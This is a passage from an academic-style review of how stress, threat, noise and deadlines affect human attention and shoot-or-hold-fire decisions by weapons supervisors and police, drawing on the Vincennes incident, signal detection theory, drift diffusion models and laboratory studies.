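Missing a cue does the most damage when that cue would have contradicted the others. An airliner flying towards a ship and an attacker flying towards it have similar ranges and courses, and a wrong label makes them look even more alike. A calm officer might have a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16, so that d′ is 2 and c is 0. If altitude served only to clear innocent aircraft, losing it would leave the hit rate unchanged but might raise the false-alarm rate to 0.5, which would lower d′ to 1 and c to −0.5. The officer would still require as strong an impression of threat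 as before, but innocent aircraft would give that impression more often, so an analyst would wrongly conclude that the officer had become readier to shoot.

### What people remember of a frightening scene

Much of the support for the idea that attention narrows comes from memory experiments, which are reviewed in *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* (Wulff and Thomas, 2021). In one, Christianson and Loftus showed people a series of pictures in which a woman either rode a bicycle or lay injured beside it. Those who saw the injury remembered the colour of her coat better and the colour of a car in the background worse. Yegiyan and Yonelinas found a similar pattern with single photographs. They counted a detail as central if removing it would change a description of the event. People who found a negative photograph highly arousing recognised its peripheral details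 less well than its central ones.

Where people look does not fully explain the difference. When Christianson and colleagues limited viewers to a single glance at the central object, those who saw the disturbing version still remembered the object better. In a study by Kim and colleagues, viewers spent as long looking at peripheral details in disturbing stories as in neutral ones, but recognised fewer of those details from the disturbing stories.

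Narrowing may be useful. Police officers who watched a domestic dispute involving a handgun recalled fewer details than those who watched one without a gun, but a larger share of what they recalled was correct. Narrowing could help a weapons supervisor in the same way if the few details they still noticed were the ones they needed.

These experiments measured memory, but a supervisor needs the information while deciding. They also aroused people with pictures or staged incidents rather than an established method of inducing stress. Wulff and Thomas note that some newer eyewitness studies used such methods and found that stress did not impair what people took in.

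### Whether threat or arousal does the narrowing

If attention narrows only under threat, this should happen to a ship's crew under attack but not to a remote supervisor. If arousal alone is enough, time pressure and high stakes could narrow the remote supervisor's attention too.

Van Steenbergen, Band and Hommel (2011), in *Threat but not arousal narrows attention*, tried to separate the effects of threat and arousal. Eleven students saw a disturbing, pleasant or neutral picture for half a second. About two seconds later a cross appeared at one side of the screen, and they had to look either at it or at the opposite side. Looking at the opposite side takes longer, because people have to suppress the urge to look at something new. The researchers treated a smaller gap between the two reaction times as a sign of more selective attention.

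Disturbing and pleasant pictures both widened the students' pupils, which indicates arousal, but only disturbing ones reduced the gap. After seeing them, the students were 11 milliseconds slower to look towards the cross and not reliably faster at looking away from it. This is weak evidence that threat matters more than arousal, because the sample was tiny and disturbing pictures tended to widen the pupils more than pleasant ones, so arousal may not have been equal. The researchers also noted that the delay might mean the students were still thinking about an unpleasant picture.

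Sørensen and Barratt replied that arousal can increase selectivity without any emotion. Researchers in their laboratory varied when participants expected a display to appear, hypothesizing that this would change arousal in the brain. In the more aroused state, participants gave more weight to the items they were looking for and separated them better from distractors, but tended to hold fewer items in visual short-term memory. Sørensen and Barratt propose that general arousal narrows attention by itself and that a threatening object then gets additional weight.

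Both sides point out that Easterbrook attributed the narrowing of attention to a drive to withdraw, although later writers usually credit him with a theory of arousal. Neither experiment exposed anyone to danger, so the evidence does not show whether remote supervisors are less prone to narrowing than a ship's crew.

### Arousal strengthens what already has priority

Easterbrook's hypothesis does not easily explain why arousal sometimes improves memory for something at the edge of a scene. Mather and Sutherland (2011), in *Arousal-biased competition in perception and memory*, proposed a more flexible rule. Objects compete for limited attention, and some have an advantage because they stand out, carry emotional meaning or matter to the person's goal. Arousal increases whatever advantage already exists. Peripheral details usually lose this competition because they have low priority, but arousal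 should increase attention to a peripheral detail that is conspicuous or important to the task.

Several experiments tested this by setting the priority in advance. Lee, Itti and Mather had people search for a line tilted at 55 degrees. The same line stood out among lines tilted at 80 degrees but hardly stood out among lines tilted at 50 degrees. Disturbing pictures shown between searches helped people learn the line's exact tilt when it stood out, but impaired their learning when it did not.

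The test most similar to detection under physical threat used tones that participants had learned to associate with an electric shock. After each tone, a face in a yellow frame and a less conspicuous scene appeared side by side, and then a dot replaced one of them. In the first experiment, with 52 people, the threatening tone sped up responses to dots that replaced the face and slowed responses to dots that replaced the scene. In a second experiment, brain scans of 20 people showed that the tone increased activity in a region that processes faces and reduced it in one that processes scenes.

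Instructions can also affect what people prioritize. Sakaki and colleagues showed people lists of objects with one odd picture in each. An emotional picture improved later memory for the object just before it when the task was to name that object, but worsened it when the task was to name the picture itself. If this carries over to weapons work, a supervisor with a standing duty to check altitude might keep checking it under stress, while one who has the information but no such duty might overlook it.

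Mather and colleagues suggest how the brain could produce this effect. During arousal, a small group of cells in the brainstem, the locus coeruleus, releases noradrenaline widely. Neurons that are already highly active release glutamate, which triggers the release of more noradrenaline nearby, and the two chemicals reinforce each other. Elsewhere, the lower concentration of noradrenaline suppresses activity. This would leave a few strong signals against weaker background activity. The proposal draws on known brain chemistry, but the behavioural findings do not depend on it being correct.

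### The balance of the experiments

The broadest review is Zsidó's *The effect of emotional arousal on visual attentional performance* (2023). He screened 123 articles and kept 32, which reported 46 experiments with an average of about 50 participants each.

The clearest result is that people searching for a target generally find it faster when it is more arousing. All 11 visual search studies of this kind found this pattern, although one found it for modern threats such as guns and the reverse for snakes. A supervisor looking for a threat might also spot a threatening track sooner. That would help in a real attack, but finding threatening objects quickly is a different skill from noticing evidence that one of them is not a threat.

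Results were mixed when the arousing picture or sound had nothing to do with the task. Five studies presented it before the task. Three of these found faster searching, but in two of the three only for conspicuous targets. The other two studies, which included five experiments, found no change in behaviour, even though brain recordings showed a response to the pictures. Seven studies presented the arousing material during the task, and most found that it made performance worse. Zsidó did not calculate effect sizes because the tasks differed too much, so his review shows only the direction of the effects. Most of the experiments also relied on standard ratings of how arousing each picture was and did not measure participants' physical arousal.

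### When stress makes people easier to distract

Marsh, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Acute stress is associated with increased auditory distraction*, found that stressed people were worse at ignoring irrelevant sounds, which is evidence against the idea that stress protects the main task from everything else. They tested 36 firefighting trainees about 15 minutes after a search-and-rescue exercise in thick smoke, at temperatures between 60 and 130°C. The comparison group was 30 university students and staff who had spent the time on ordinary office or classroom activities. Everyone pressed a key to show whether an arrow pointed left or right. A sound came before each arrow, usually the same tone but sometimes a burst of noise or a spoken word.

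In the first of four blocks, the noise burst slowed the trainees by 41 milliseconds and the comparison group by 23. By the last block, the delays had fallen to 12 and 11 milliseconds. Both groups stayed above 90% accuracy, and spoken words did not produce the same difference between them. The researchers did not assign people to the groups at random, and the trainees had also been through heat and heavy exertion, so stress may not explain the whole difference.

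Among trainees who gave complete saliva samples, average cortisol was higher after the task than before it. By then, their extra distraction had disappeared and their reported stress had returned to its starting level. Distraction therefore seems to have followed the fast stress response more closely than the slow one, which raises cortisol.

Brain recordings support a fast effect of stress. *Stress across timescales*, a 2026 review of stress and hearing by Dor and Resnik, describes a study that used two identical clicks half a second apart. The brain normally responds less to the second click, but painfully cold water weakened this filtering, which had partly recovered within 30 minutes. Another cold-water study found a weaker brain signal of selective attention before cortisol had risen. Some results in the review don't fit this pattern. For instance, after five minutes of public speaking,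 people with a large cortisol response needed louder sounds to trigger a protective reflex in the ear.

In some experiments, stress neither narrows attention nor makes people more distractible. In the first experiment of *Flexible processing of distractor stimuli under stress*, the stressed group's anxiety, blood pressure and cortisol rose, but distractors affected them no more or less than they affected the unstressed group.

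Arousal-biased competition offers the most promising way to reconcile these results. A sudden burst of noise among identical tones is conspicuous, so arousal should make it draw more attention, just as it does for a conspicuous target. A faint number in the corner of a screen is not conspicuous, so it should receive less attention. A frightened officer could therefore fail to check the altitude but still turn round at every shout. However, almost any result will fit this explanation if researchers decide afterwards what had priority. Nobody has measured what has priority for a crew at a weapons display, so predictions about particular cues there are still guesses.

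The difficulty of the main task may also matter. An easy task, such as pressing a key for an arrow, leaves plenty of attention free for distraction. In one experiment in Zsidó's review, arousing pictures interfered with an easy counting task but not with a hard one. But strong fears may be an exception. *Acute Stress and Perceptual Load Consume the Same Attentional Resources* describes an experiment in which people afraid of spiders searched for letters around an irrelevant spider picture. Their brains responded strongly to the spider no matter how crowded the letter display was.

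### What noise does besides frightening people

Noise can interfere with a crew that feels no stress. The simplest way is masking, in which an unwanted sound occupies the same frequencies as speech at the same moment, so the listener can't separate them. How well the listener understands speech depends mainly on how much louder it is than the noise. If a speaker and the background both become 10 decibels louder, the speech becomes little easier to understand. On a shared voice circuit, other people's speech is part of the noise, so a person who shouts in every gap makes everyone else harder to hear.

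Masking tends to remove short or quiet words, however important they are. Listeners can misunderstand a report that an aircraft is "ascending" because gunfire or another voice covers one syllable. Investigators should therefore rule out masking before they blame a missed report on narrowed attention. In the Vincennes case they could not, because the ship did not record its internal voice circuits.

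A sound can also draw attention away from a screen even when it doesn't drown out speech. The tones and noise bursts in the firefighter study were only about 65 decibels, roughly as loud as conversation. The bursts delayed people because they were unexpected, and the delay shrank with repetition, which suggests that a steady background roar may distract less than an occasional alarm or shout. Emotional content adds to the effect. In another study in Zsidó's review, people did simple sums while hearing irrelevant recordings, and arousing recordings reduced both their performance and their brains' response to what they were looking at. The sounds in both studies were much quieter than a ship's gun.

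People can also miss a sound that is loud enough to hear. Pilots in flight simulators have failed to notice an alarm while handling a difficult landing, which researchers call inattentional deafness. The simulations did not put the pilots in danger, so they show the effect of a heavy workload but not how much fear would add. In a laboratory study by Dor and Resnik, men's brains responded more strongly to changes in a series of sounds after a stressful arithmetic test, but the later signals associated with deliberate attention weakened and the men detected fewer of the sounds they were supposed to report. An alarm may therefore register in the brain without affecting the person's decision. Making the alarm louder would keep other noise from drowning it out, but might do little to correct this failure of attention.

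### Centre and edge on a weapons display

People watching a weapons display attend most to whatever the task, the danger and the last few reports have made important, which may not be in the middle of the screen. The captain of the Vincennes focused on the gunboats. The officers following the aircraft probably focused on its symbol, its shrinking range and the label "F-14", and paid less attention to the altitude panel, the airline timetable and a colleague's suggestion that it was a commercial flight. In a targeting cell, the box that software draws around a suspected target is likely to get more attention than a person walking into the corner of the picture.

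A number on a second screen is especially easy to lose track of. Flight 655 climbed by more than 1,000 feet in the minute before the captain turned the firing key. To notice this, an officer had to look at the panel, read the number, remember it, and look back later to compare. If the steps are independent, someone who completes each one 90% of the time will finish the whole check 66% of the time. At 80% for each step, this falls to 41%. Stress could affect remembering as well as looking, if Sørensen and Barratt are right that arousal reduces visual short-term memory.

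Laboratory delays of 11 or even 41 milliseconds would hardly matter in a one-minute decision window. Researchers use these delays to detect a shift in attention. The danger in a weapons engagement is that someone never makes the check, and researchers cannot tell from slower key presses in an experiment how often that would happen.

Studies of people at work, or in realistic simulations of it, give a better idea of how often observers miss things. Wulff and Thomas collect several studies of inattentional blindness, in which trained observers failed to notice something in plain view because they were attending to something else.

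| Observers | Task | Unexpected object or event | Share who missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced police officers | Simulated traffic stop | Gun on the dashboard | 33% |
| Police trainees | Simulated traffic stop | Gun on the dashboard | 58% |
| Radiologists | Searching lung scans for nodules | Picture of a gorilla | 83% |
| Military personnel | Watching surveillance video | Woman leaving a suspicious package | 61% |
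| Novices | Watching surveillance video | Woman leaving a suspicious package | 50% |

The surveillance study most closely resembles the work of a targeting cell, because its military participants monitored such video as their job. They missed the package about as often as novices did, so their experience did not help them notice it. Experience did seem to help the police officers, though a third of them still overlooked a gun.

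People can miss an unexpected object even when it is dangerous. In an experiment by Gao and Jia, 60% of people noticed an unexpected threatening object, such as a gun, during an easy task, compared with 35% for a harmless one. During a harder task, the figures fell to 35% and 19%, and the difference was no longer statistically reliable. In one experiment, Calvillo and Hawkins found that people noticed threatening objects less often than harmless ones.

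These studies show that capable observers miss important things even without a deliberate stressor, but not that stress makes the problem worse. When Wulff and Thomas wrote their review, they knew of no experiment that had manipulated stress and measured inattentional blindness. The firefighter study tested people after a realistic emergency exercise, but their task was to sort arrows. The claim that threat narrows a supervisor's view of a weapons display therefore rests mainly on experiments in which volunteers looked at pictures, letters and lines, with the Vincennes as a suggestive case.

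A study of real operators would need to measure more than where they looked. In eye-tracking experiments, people who missed an unexpected object were about as likely to have looked at or near it as people who saw it. So a recording of a supervisor's gaze passing over the altitude panel would not prove that the supervisor had taken in the number.

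## How deadlines and stress change the way people decide

A person who has noticed the right information still has to decide how long to keep looking and how to weigh what they have found. Deadlines and acute stress can change both decisions, but either can occur without the other. An officer in a quiet headquarters with 72 seconds for each target nomination may be calm but too rushed to check each one properly. The crew of a ship that has just been hit may be terrified but have 20 minutes before the next aircraft comes within range.

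Researchers have mostly studied deadlines and stress separately. In the main deadline experiments, they timed people's choices without measuring stress. In most stress experiments, they put people through something unpleasant and then tested their thinking.

### Three ways of coping with a deadline

People under time pressure can look at each piece of information more briefly (which psychologists call acceleration), consider only the most important information (filtration), or switch to a simpler rule for choosing. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986) looked for all three responses in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, a study funded by the US Office of Naval Research.

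Sixteen students made 40 choices, each among four gambles. In each choice, the gambles had the same four possible outcomes with the same probabilities but paid different amounts, from one cent to $9.99. Boxes on a computer screen hid the numbers, and each box opened only while the student held the cursor over it, so the computer could record what students looked at, in what order and for how long. Half the choices had no time limit. In the other half, a clock counted down 15 seconds, after which the boxes stayed shut and the student had to choose. Students in a pilot study had taken about 50 seconds when they had no time limit.

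With the deadline, students opened boxes about 17 times per choice instead of 35. They spent 0.49 seconds on each box instead of 0.67, and the share of time they spent on the most likely outcome rose from 37% to 40%. They also showed signs of using a simpler rule, shifting somewhat from studying one gamble in full toward comparing all the gambles on one outcome. That shift narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), but students also spread their time less evenly across the outcomes, and this change was statistically significant.

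The researchers scored the choices on a scale where 0 is as good as picking at random and 1 means always choosing the gamble with the highest average payout. In the first 20 choices, students scored 0.63 without a deadline and 0.33 with one. In the last 20, they scored 0.61 without a deadline and 0.63 with one, so they had learned to cope with it in less than an hour. A supervisor who meets an unfamiliar kind of attack is more like a student at the start of the session.

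Ten other students did the same task with a 25-second limit. They also looked at each box more briefly, but the evidence that they dropped information was weaker, and they did not change how they compared the gambles. Payne and colleagues suggested that people facing a deadline first speed up, then leave out information, and change how they compare options only when neither is enough. This is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of two small groups, and no student faced both limits.

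If people adapt to time pressure in this order, a supervisor with slightly too little time will do the normal checks faster, and one with far too little will switch to a different, simpler check. A reviewer could not tell which had happened from a log that records only the answer and the time.

### When a simpler rule is good enough

Payne and colleagues also used a computer simulation to measure how much accuracy simpler rules lose. They broke each rule into small operations, such as reading a number or comparing two, and imposed deadlines by limiting the number of operations, to as few as 50.

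Full weighing multiplies an option's value on each attribute by that attribute's importance, adds the results and picks the option with the highest total. Equal weighting adds the values but ignores importance. A one-attribute rule picks the option that is best on the most important attribute. Elimination discards every option that falls below a cut-off on the most important attribute, then does the same with the next attribute until one option is left. In the table, 1 means a rule does as well as full weighing with unlimited time, and 0 means it does as well as choosing at random.

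| Rule | Operations needed | Similar importance, no limit | Similar importance, severe limit | Unequal importance, no limit | Unequal importance, severe limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weighing | 160 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Equal weighting | 85 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| One attribute | 60 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Elimination | about 87 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

Under the severe time limit, full weighing, the most thorough rule, did worst. It involves evaluating each option completely before starting on the next, so time ran out before some options were considered. Elimination still did well because it starts by checking every option on the most important attribute.

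The best shortcut depended on the problem. Ignoring the lesser attributes is appropriate when one matters much more than the others, and equal weighting is better when they matter about equally or nobody knows which matters most (Pachur, 2022). Equal weighting also works well only when some options are plainly bad. When the researchers removed every option that was inferior on all attributes, equal weighting's score without a time limit fell to 0.41 when the attributes were similarly important and 0.27 when they were not.

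These results apply most directly when a targeting cell has to choose which of several targets to strike first, where a quick look at all of them will usually work better than a thorough study of two. The results apply less well to deciding whether each target is lawful, because a building that contains civilians is the wrong target however it compares with the others.

Similar reasoning applies to judging a single radar contact, although the task is different. Suppose that threats and non-threats are equally common and that each cue independently points one way or the other. If five cues are each right 70% of the time, an officer who follows the majority will be right 84% of the time, compared with 70% for an officer who follows only one cue. Now suppose that one cue is right 90% of the time and three others are each right 60% of the time. Even if all three contradict the best cue, the best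 cue is still more likely to be right, so an officer who ignores the other three will make no more mistakes than one who weighs all four.

The second officer could still make a serious mistake when deciding whether to approve weapon use. When the best cue indicates a threat and the other three disagree, the probability of a threat is 73%, compared with 90% based on the best cue alone. A supervisor who wants to be at least 80% sure before firing should hold fire, but would not know this from the best cue alone. The simulation does not capture this kind of loss because it averages scores over many choices among gambles, and a rule with a high average can still fail in the rare case where a neglected detail would have prevented a disaster.

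### Deciding how much evidence is enough

Signal detection theory does not include time, so it cannot describe how someone trades speed against accuracy. *Basic Processes in Dynamic Decision Making* (Harman, Zhang and Greening, 2019) reviews the drift diffusion model, which can describe this trade-off. It is a sequential-sampling model, in which a person gathers evidence moment by moment and answers once the total reaches a threshold. Researchers have applied the drift diffusion model to police decisions to shoot.

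Let the evidence start at 0 and move towards the correct answer at an average rate v, with random noise pushing it back and forth. The person gives the correct answer if the total reaches +a and the wrong answer if it reaches −a. If the noise has unit size and the person has no bias at the start, then

accuracy = 1/(1 + e^(−2av))

mean decision time = (a/v)·tanh(av),

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 and levels off at 1.

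If both answers were equally likely at the start, an evidence total of size x makes the answer it favours e^(2vx) times as likely as the other. The person stops when x reaches a, so the odds of being right are e^(2av) to 1, which gives the first formula. For the second, let P be the accuracy. The final total is +a with probability P and −a otherwise, so its average is a(2P − 1), which equals a·tanh(av). Evidence builds up at an average rate v, so the mean time is this average divided by v.

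The numbers below illustrate the model and do not come from measurements of real supervisors. The units of time are arbitrary.

| Situation | Rate v | Threshold a | Accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 3.05 |
| Hurried | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| Taking in less information | 0.25 | 2 | 73% | 3.70 |
| Extra careful | 0.5 | 3 | 95% | 5.43 |

Halving the evidence threshold cuts the average decision time by 70% and lowers accuracy from 88% to 73%. If people respond to a deadline by lowering their threshold, they make more mistakes even though they perceive the situation as clearly as before. Someone who takes in evidence at half the rate, perhaps because of stress or noise, makes as many mistakes as the hurried person but takes slightly longer than the unhurried one. Researchers therefore need decision times as well as error rates to tell haste from poor perception.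 Harman and colleagues point out that quite different combinations of rate and threshold can produce similar choices.

The threshold a is easy to confuse with the decision criterion c. A lower a means the person needs less evidence for either answer, while a lower c means they lean towards "threat". If threats and non-threats give equally strong evidence, halving a reduces d′ from about 2.4 to 1.2 and leaves c at 0. The person has stopped looking sooner, but an analyst who saw only the hits and false alarms might conclude that they had become worse at recognising threats.

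The model also suggests why expectations could do more harm when time is short. Someone who already expects an attack starts closer to the "threat" threshold, say at 0.5 instead of 0. With the unhurried threshold of 2, this raises the false-alarm rate from 12% to 21%. With the hurried threshold of 1, the rate rises from 27% to 54%, because the person decides before the evidence can correct the expectation.

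### Acute stress and the control of thought

*The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) combined 51 studies with 2,486 participants. Executive functions are the mental abilities people use to plan and control what they do. The studies had to use an established stressor, one with the features known to cause stress, or a biological measure that separates stress from mere arousal.

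The review reports each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between the stressed and unstressed groups' average scores in standard deviations. Working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and update it, was worse under stress (g = −0.20). An average stressed person would score at about the 42nd percentile of the unstressed group. Cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch to a new rule when the old one stops working, was also worse (g = −0.30), but that estimate comes from only six studies with 280 participants.

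Stress had almost no overall effect on inhibition because the average combined two opposite effects. Stressed people were worse at ignoring irrelevant information (−0.21), which fits the finding that firefighting trainees were slower after a sudden noise, but better at holding back an action they were about to take (+0.30). Harman and colleagues describe a similar result, in which people who might receive an electric shock were less likely to press a key when they should have held back. This counts against the idea that frightened people lose control of their trigger finger, although the evidence in the review was only just statistically reliable. Holding back a key press when a signal appears is also simpler than doubting an identification that everyone else in the room accepts.

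Stress harmed working memory more when people had to remember more. The effect was −0.30 when the memory load was high. When it was not, the effect was −0.05, which could easily be chance. An operator under stress may therefore still remember one altitude for a few seconds fairly well, but may struggle to keep track of several contacts and two voice circuits. The harm was greater with more severe stressors, and in studies that better controlled for medication, illness, smoking and other things that distort the stress response. In the best-controlled studies with a high memory load, the estimated effect was −0.52.

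Working memory was also worse in studies with a longer delay between the stressor and the test. The average effect could therefore overstate the harm to a ship's crew in the first minutes of an attack and understate it for a targeting cell later in a shift. However, other differences between the studies may explain the trend, and it disappeared when the researchers adjusted for how well each study had controlled for outside influences.

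Cortisol does not seem to explain these effects. Stressors that raised cortisol more did not harm working memory more, and giving people cortisol as a drug produced different results from stressing them. A supervisor's cortisol level would therefore be a poor guide to how well they can think.

Critics questioned combining such varied stressors and tests. In their reply, Shields and Yonelinas (2016) agreed that separate analyses of particular stressors and tasks would be better. Few of the studies they had combined resembled weapons work, so the averages are more useful for predicting which abilities are vulnerable than how many mistakes a crew will make.

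Stress may also affect which rule a person uses. *Stress and Decision Making*, a review by Porcelli and Delgado (2017), reports early research suggesting that stress biases decisions towards habit, which agrees with Krugers and Joëls. Under stress, a supervisor who habitually approves whatever a trusted colleague proposes might find it harder to stop and ask why.

### Whether stress makes people take more risks

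*Risky Decision Making Under Stressful Conditions* (Dreyer, Stephen and colleagues, 2022) summarises the main meta-analysis of stress and risk-taking, by Starcke and Brand. Across 32 studies with 1,829 participants, stressed people were more likely to take risks, but only in tasks where taking risks was a losing strategy. The effect was 0.26 standard deviations in those tasks and 0.01 in others. Socially stressful tests, such as public speaking, raised risk-taking by 0.19 standard deviations. Physical stressors, such as cold water, raised it by 0.09, which was not statistically reliable. Participants' sex made no clear difference overall.

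This pattern suggests that stressed people make worse decisions, not that they enjoy risk. In a task where the safe option is better, people who are confused or slow to learn from losses will choose the risky option more often. The review *Risk and Reward Are Processed Differently in Decisions Made Under Stress* offers a possible mechanism. Stress made people more likely to repeat choices that had brought rewards and less able to avoid choices that had turned out badly.

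Individual experiments still contradict each other. Dreyer and colleagues stressed half of 80 students and had all of them play a card game in which risky choices lose money in the long run. The stressed students whose cortisol rose most made safer choices than unstressed students or stressed students whose cortisol rose little. *Making decisions immediately post-stress* (2025) found that people took fewer risks after stress. The safe option in that experiment was always a certain win, so the researchers suggest that stressed people may have preferred it because it took less thought.

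The 2024 meta-analysis *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* tested the related idea that stress makes people choose a small reward now over a larger one later. Across 11 studies, it found no consistent difference between stressed and unstressed people. The estimate was imprecise, so a moderate effect in one direction or a small one in the other remains possible.

These findings don't show whether stress makes a supervisor more likely to approve an attack. In a gambling task, the experimenter knows which option is risky. A supervisor facing an unidentified aircraft takes a risk either way, because firing may kill passengers and waiting may kill the supervisor's own crew. A general increase in risk-taking could therefore make the supervisor either more or less likely to approve an attack. Experiments in which people decide whether to shoot are better suited to this question.

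### High stakes, care and choking

High stakes could make people more careful, which the sequential-sampling model represents as a higher threshold. Raising the threshold a from 2 to 3 in the example increases accuracy from 88% to 95%, but it also increases the average decision time from 3.05 units to 5.43. If the decision window closes after four units, the supervisor will often have to answer before they are as certain as they wanted to be.

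More care does not necessarily mean fewer approvals. Suppose a target is a real threat with probability p, failing to stop a real threat causes harm M, and attacking a harmless target causes harm F. A supervisor who wants to minimise the expected harm should fire when p is greater than F/(F + M). If both harms become ten times greater, this threshold stays the same. Raising the stakes equally on both sides therefore gives the supervisor a reason to gather more evidence, but no reason to favour firing or holding fire.

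Trying harder to be accurate can also lead to worse results when delay does harm. *When time is money* reports two experiments in which delay reduced what people could earn. Participants who aimed for accuracy earned less on average than those who aimed to save effort. An air-defence officer who keeps looking for certainty may likewise lose the chance to fire a warning shot, change course or intercept the target at a safe distance.

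High stakes can also make people choke, or perform worse than usual because the outcome matters so much. Psychologists have two main explanations. One is that worry takes up working memory the task needs, which should most impair calculation, comparison and keeping track of several contacts. The other is that people disrupt a normally automatic skill by trying to control it consciously, which should most impair practised sequences, such as the button presses needed to launch a missile.

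The results of Shields and colleagues fit the explanation based on worry, because stress mainly harmed working memory when people had a lot to remember. Many of the stressors in their analysis involved performing in front of judges, which raises the stakes mildly. But the judges also added embarrassment, so the results are not conclusive. Such experiments also cannot show whether a supervisor who believes that a wrong answer will kill hundreds of people would become more careful or choke.

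Experience may also change how strongly a supervisor feels the stakes. Harman and colleagues review experiments in which people gave a rare outcome too much weight when they read its odds, and too little when they learned about it through repeated choices. A supervisor who has approved hundreds of attacks without a known mistake might therefore come to underestimate the chance of a wrongful killing. But people can also learn fear from seeing or hearing what happened to others. The captains sent to the Gulf after the attack on USS Stark had not been on board, but they knew what had happened to a crew that failed to fire.

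## How threat changes the decision to shoot

Researchers who work with police officers and soldiers use a shooting task, which is closer to an approval decision than a gambling game is. A figure appears, and the participant has a moment to decide whether it is dangerous and either fire or hold fire. Researchers add the prospect of pain to test whether danger changes the mistakes people make.

### The task and its four outcomes

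In a shoot/don't-shoot task, some figures are threats, usually because they have a gun. Others hold something harmless, such as a phone, or show empty hands. Besides hits and false alarms, the possible outcomes are misses (not firing at a threat) and correct rejections (holding fire at a harmless figure).

The table shows invented results for a person who meets 100 armed and 100 harmless figures. In the middle column the person has become more inclined to shoot, and in the last they have become worse at telling armed figures from harmless ones.

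| | Calm | Readier to shoot | Worse at telling them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed figures shot | 90 | 96 | 83 |
| Armed figures missed | 10 | 4 | 17 |
| Harmless figures shot | 20 | about 36 | 30 |
| Harmless figures spared | 80 | about 64 | 70 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 2.12 | about 2.12 | 1.50 |
| Criterion, c | −0.22 | about −0.69 | −0.22 |

False alarms rise in both cases, but hits rise in one and fall in the other.

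The person in the middle column stops six more armed figures and shoots 16 more harmless ones. If only two in every 100 radar contacts are hostile, the same shift leads to about 130 more attacks on harmless contacts for each additional hostile contact stopped.

A lower criterion is not necessarily a mistake. Let q be the probability of a threat before the person looks, with M and F again the harm from a miss and from a wrong attack. In the signal detection model, an impression exactly at the cut-off is e^(d′c) times as likely to come from a threat as from a non-threat. Multiplying this by q/(1 − q) gives the odds that the figure is a threat, and firing is worthwhile when those odds exceed F/M. The criterion that minimises expected harm is therefore

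c = (1/d′) · ln[(1 − q)F/(qM)].

If threats and non-threats are equally common, a criterion of −0.22 suits someone who considers failing to shoot a threat 1.6 times as harmful as shooting a non-threat, and a criterion of −0.69 suits someone who considers it 4.3 times as harmful. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the same two values suit people who expect 61% and 81% of figures to be threats. Fear of being hit and an expectation of attack can therefore produce the same change in the criterion, so researchers need other evidence to tell them apart.

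### Police officers facing a suspect who could shoot back

*Shoot or don't shoot?* (Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans, 2012) reports an experiment in which 36 police officers faced life-size video of suspects who appeared suddenly and either fired a gun or surrendered. *The Anxiety Bias*, an online summary of the experiment, describes the set-up. The officers had about 15 years of service on average. They stood five metres from the screen with a pistol that fired blanks and a laser beam. In 48 trials, an air-powered cannon shot small plastic balls at their legs when the suspect had a gun, and each officer was hit between five and seven times. In another 48 trials, the officers knew the cannon was off. Their heart rates and reported anxiety were higher when it was on.

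With the cannon on, officers shot 18.29% of the suspects who surrendered, compared with 11.81% without it, according to *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force* (Li and Cui, 2026), a review of 15 eye-tracking studies. The review calls this nearly a doubling, but it is a rise of about 55%. Officers also shot armed suspects sooner with the cannon on, after 467 milliseconds instead of 493, and their aim got worse. A later experiment by the same group found a similar difference, with wrong shots rising from 9.74% under low threat to 16.51% under high threat.

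Nieuwenhuys and colleagues interpreted the result as a bias towards shooting, but the false-alarm rates alone do not rule out some loss of sensitivity. If officers had fired at 98% of armed suspects whether or not the cannon was on, for example, c (the measure of bias) would have fallen from about −0.43 to −0.57, but d′ (the measure of sensitivity) would also have fallen, from about 3.2 to 3.0. When people already shoot nearly every armed suspect, their hit rate can hardly rise, so a change in readiness to shoot is hard to distinguish from a small loss of ability to tell armed from unarmed suspects.

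The timing of the mistakes supports the researchers' interpretation. Officers fired wrong shots about 80 to 100 milliseconds sooner than correct ones, with or without the cannon. If they had always gathered evidence from the same starting point, and the two kinds of suspect had been equally easy to identify, the simple drift diffusion model would predict equal average times for right and wrong shots. The faster wrong shots suggest officers had sometimes almost decided to fire before they could see what the suspect was doing. Many officers said the first sight of a suspect was often enough to make them shoot when the cannon was on.

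### Soldiers threatened with a shock

When mistakes could bring a shock from a belt they wore, the soldiers in Cantelon and colleagues' study fired at enemies slightly farther away, which means they decided sooner, and rated their confidence at 3.3 out of 5 instead of 3.8. The threat of shock did not reliably change d′, which measures how well they told enemies from friends, or c, which measures their bias toward or against shooting. Average d′ was higher with shocks (1.4) than with vibrations (1.1), but this difference could be chance.

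The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Each soldier made only 15 shooting decisions per session. If about half the figures were enemies, one different decision about an enemy would have changed the soldier's hit rate by more than ten percentage points. The finding about earlier decisions is also fragile. The difference in distance was only about 5%, and it did not appear as an overall effect when the researchers analysed just the clear and moderately blurred camouflage patterns.

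*Linking Emotional Reactivity Between Laboratory Tasks and Immersive Environments* (Roy, Wasylyshyn and colleagues, 2019) used many more trials and did find a loss of accuracy. It analysed 25 men from the US infantry and special reaction teams, who moved around a simulated quarry with a modified rifle. Figures appeared in pairs for two seconds. On half the trials both were friendly, and on the rest one was an enemy firing a pistol. Each man did 128 trials in which errors could bring a shock and 128 in which they could bring a vibration. Accuracy was 84% with shocks and 87% with vibrations, or about four more errors per 128 trials with shocks. The researchers combined hits and correct rejections into one score, so the result does not show whether the men became readier to shoot or less able to recognise an enemy.

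### From freezing to action

People in danger often stop moving and their hearts slow down before they act. Psychologists call this freezing. *Neural Dynamics of Shooting Decisions and the Switch from Freeze to Fight* (Hashemi, Gladwin and colleagues, 2019) presents evidence that freezing helps people prepare to act, though it may look like a failure to respond.

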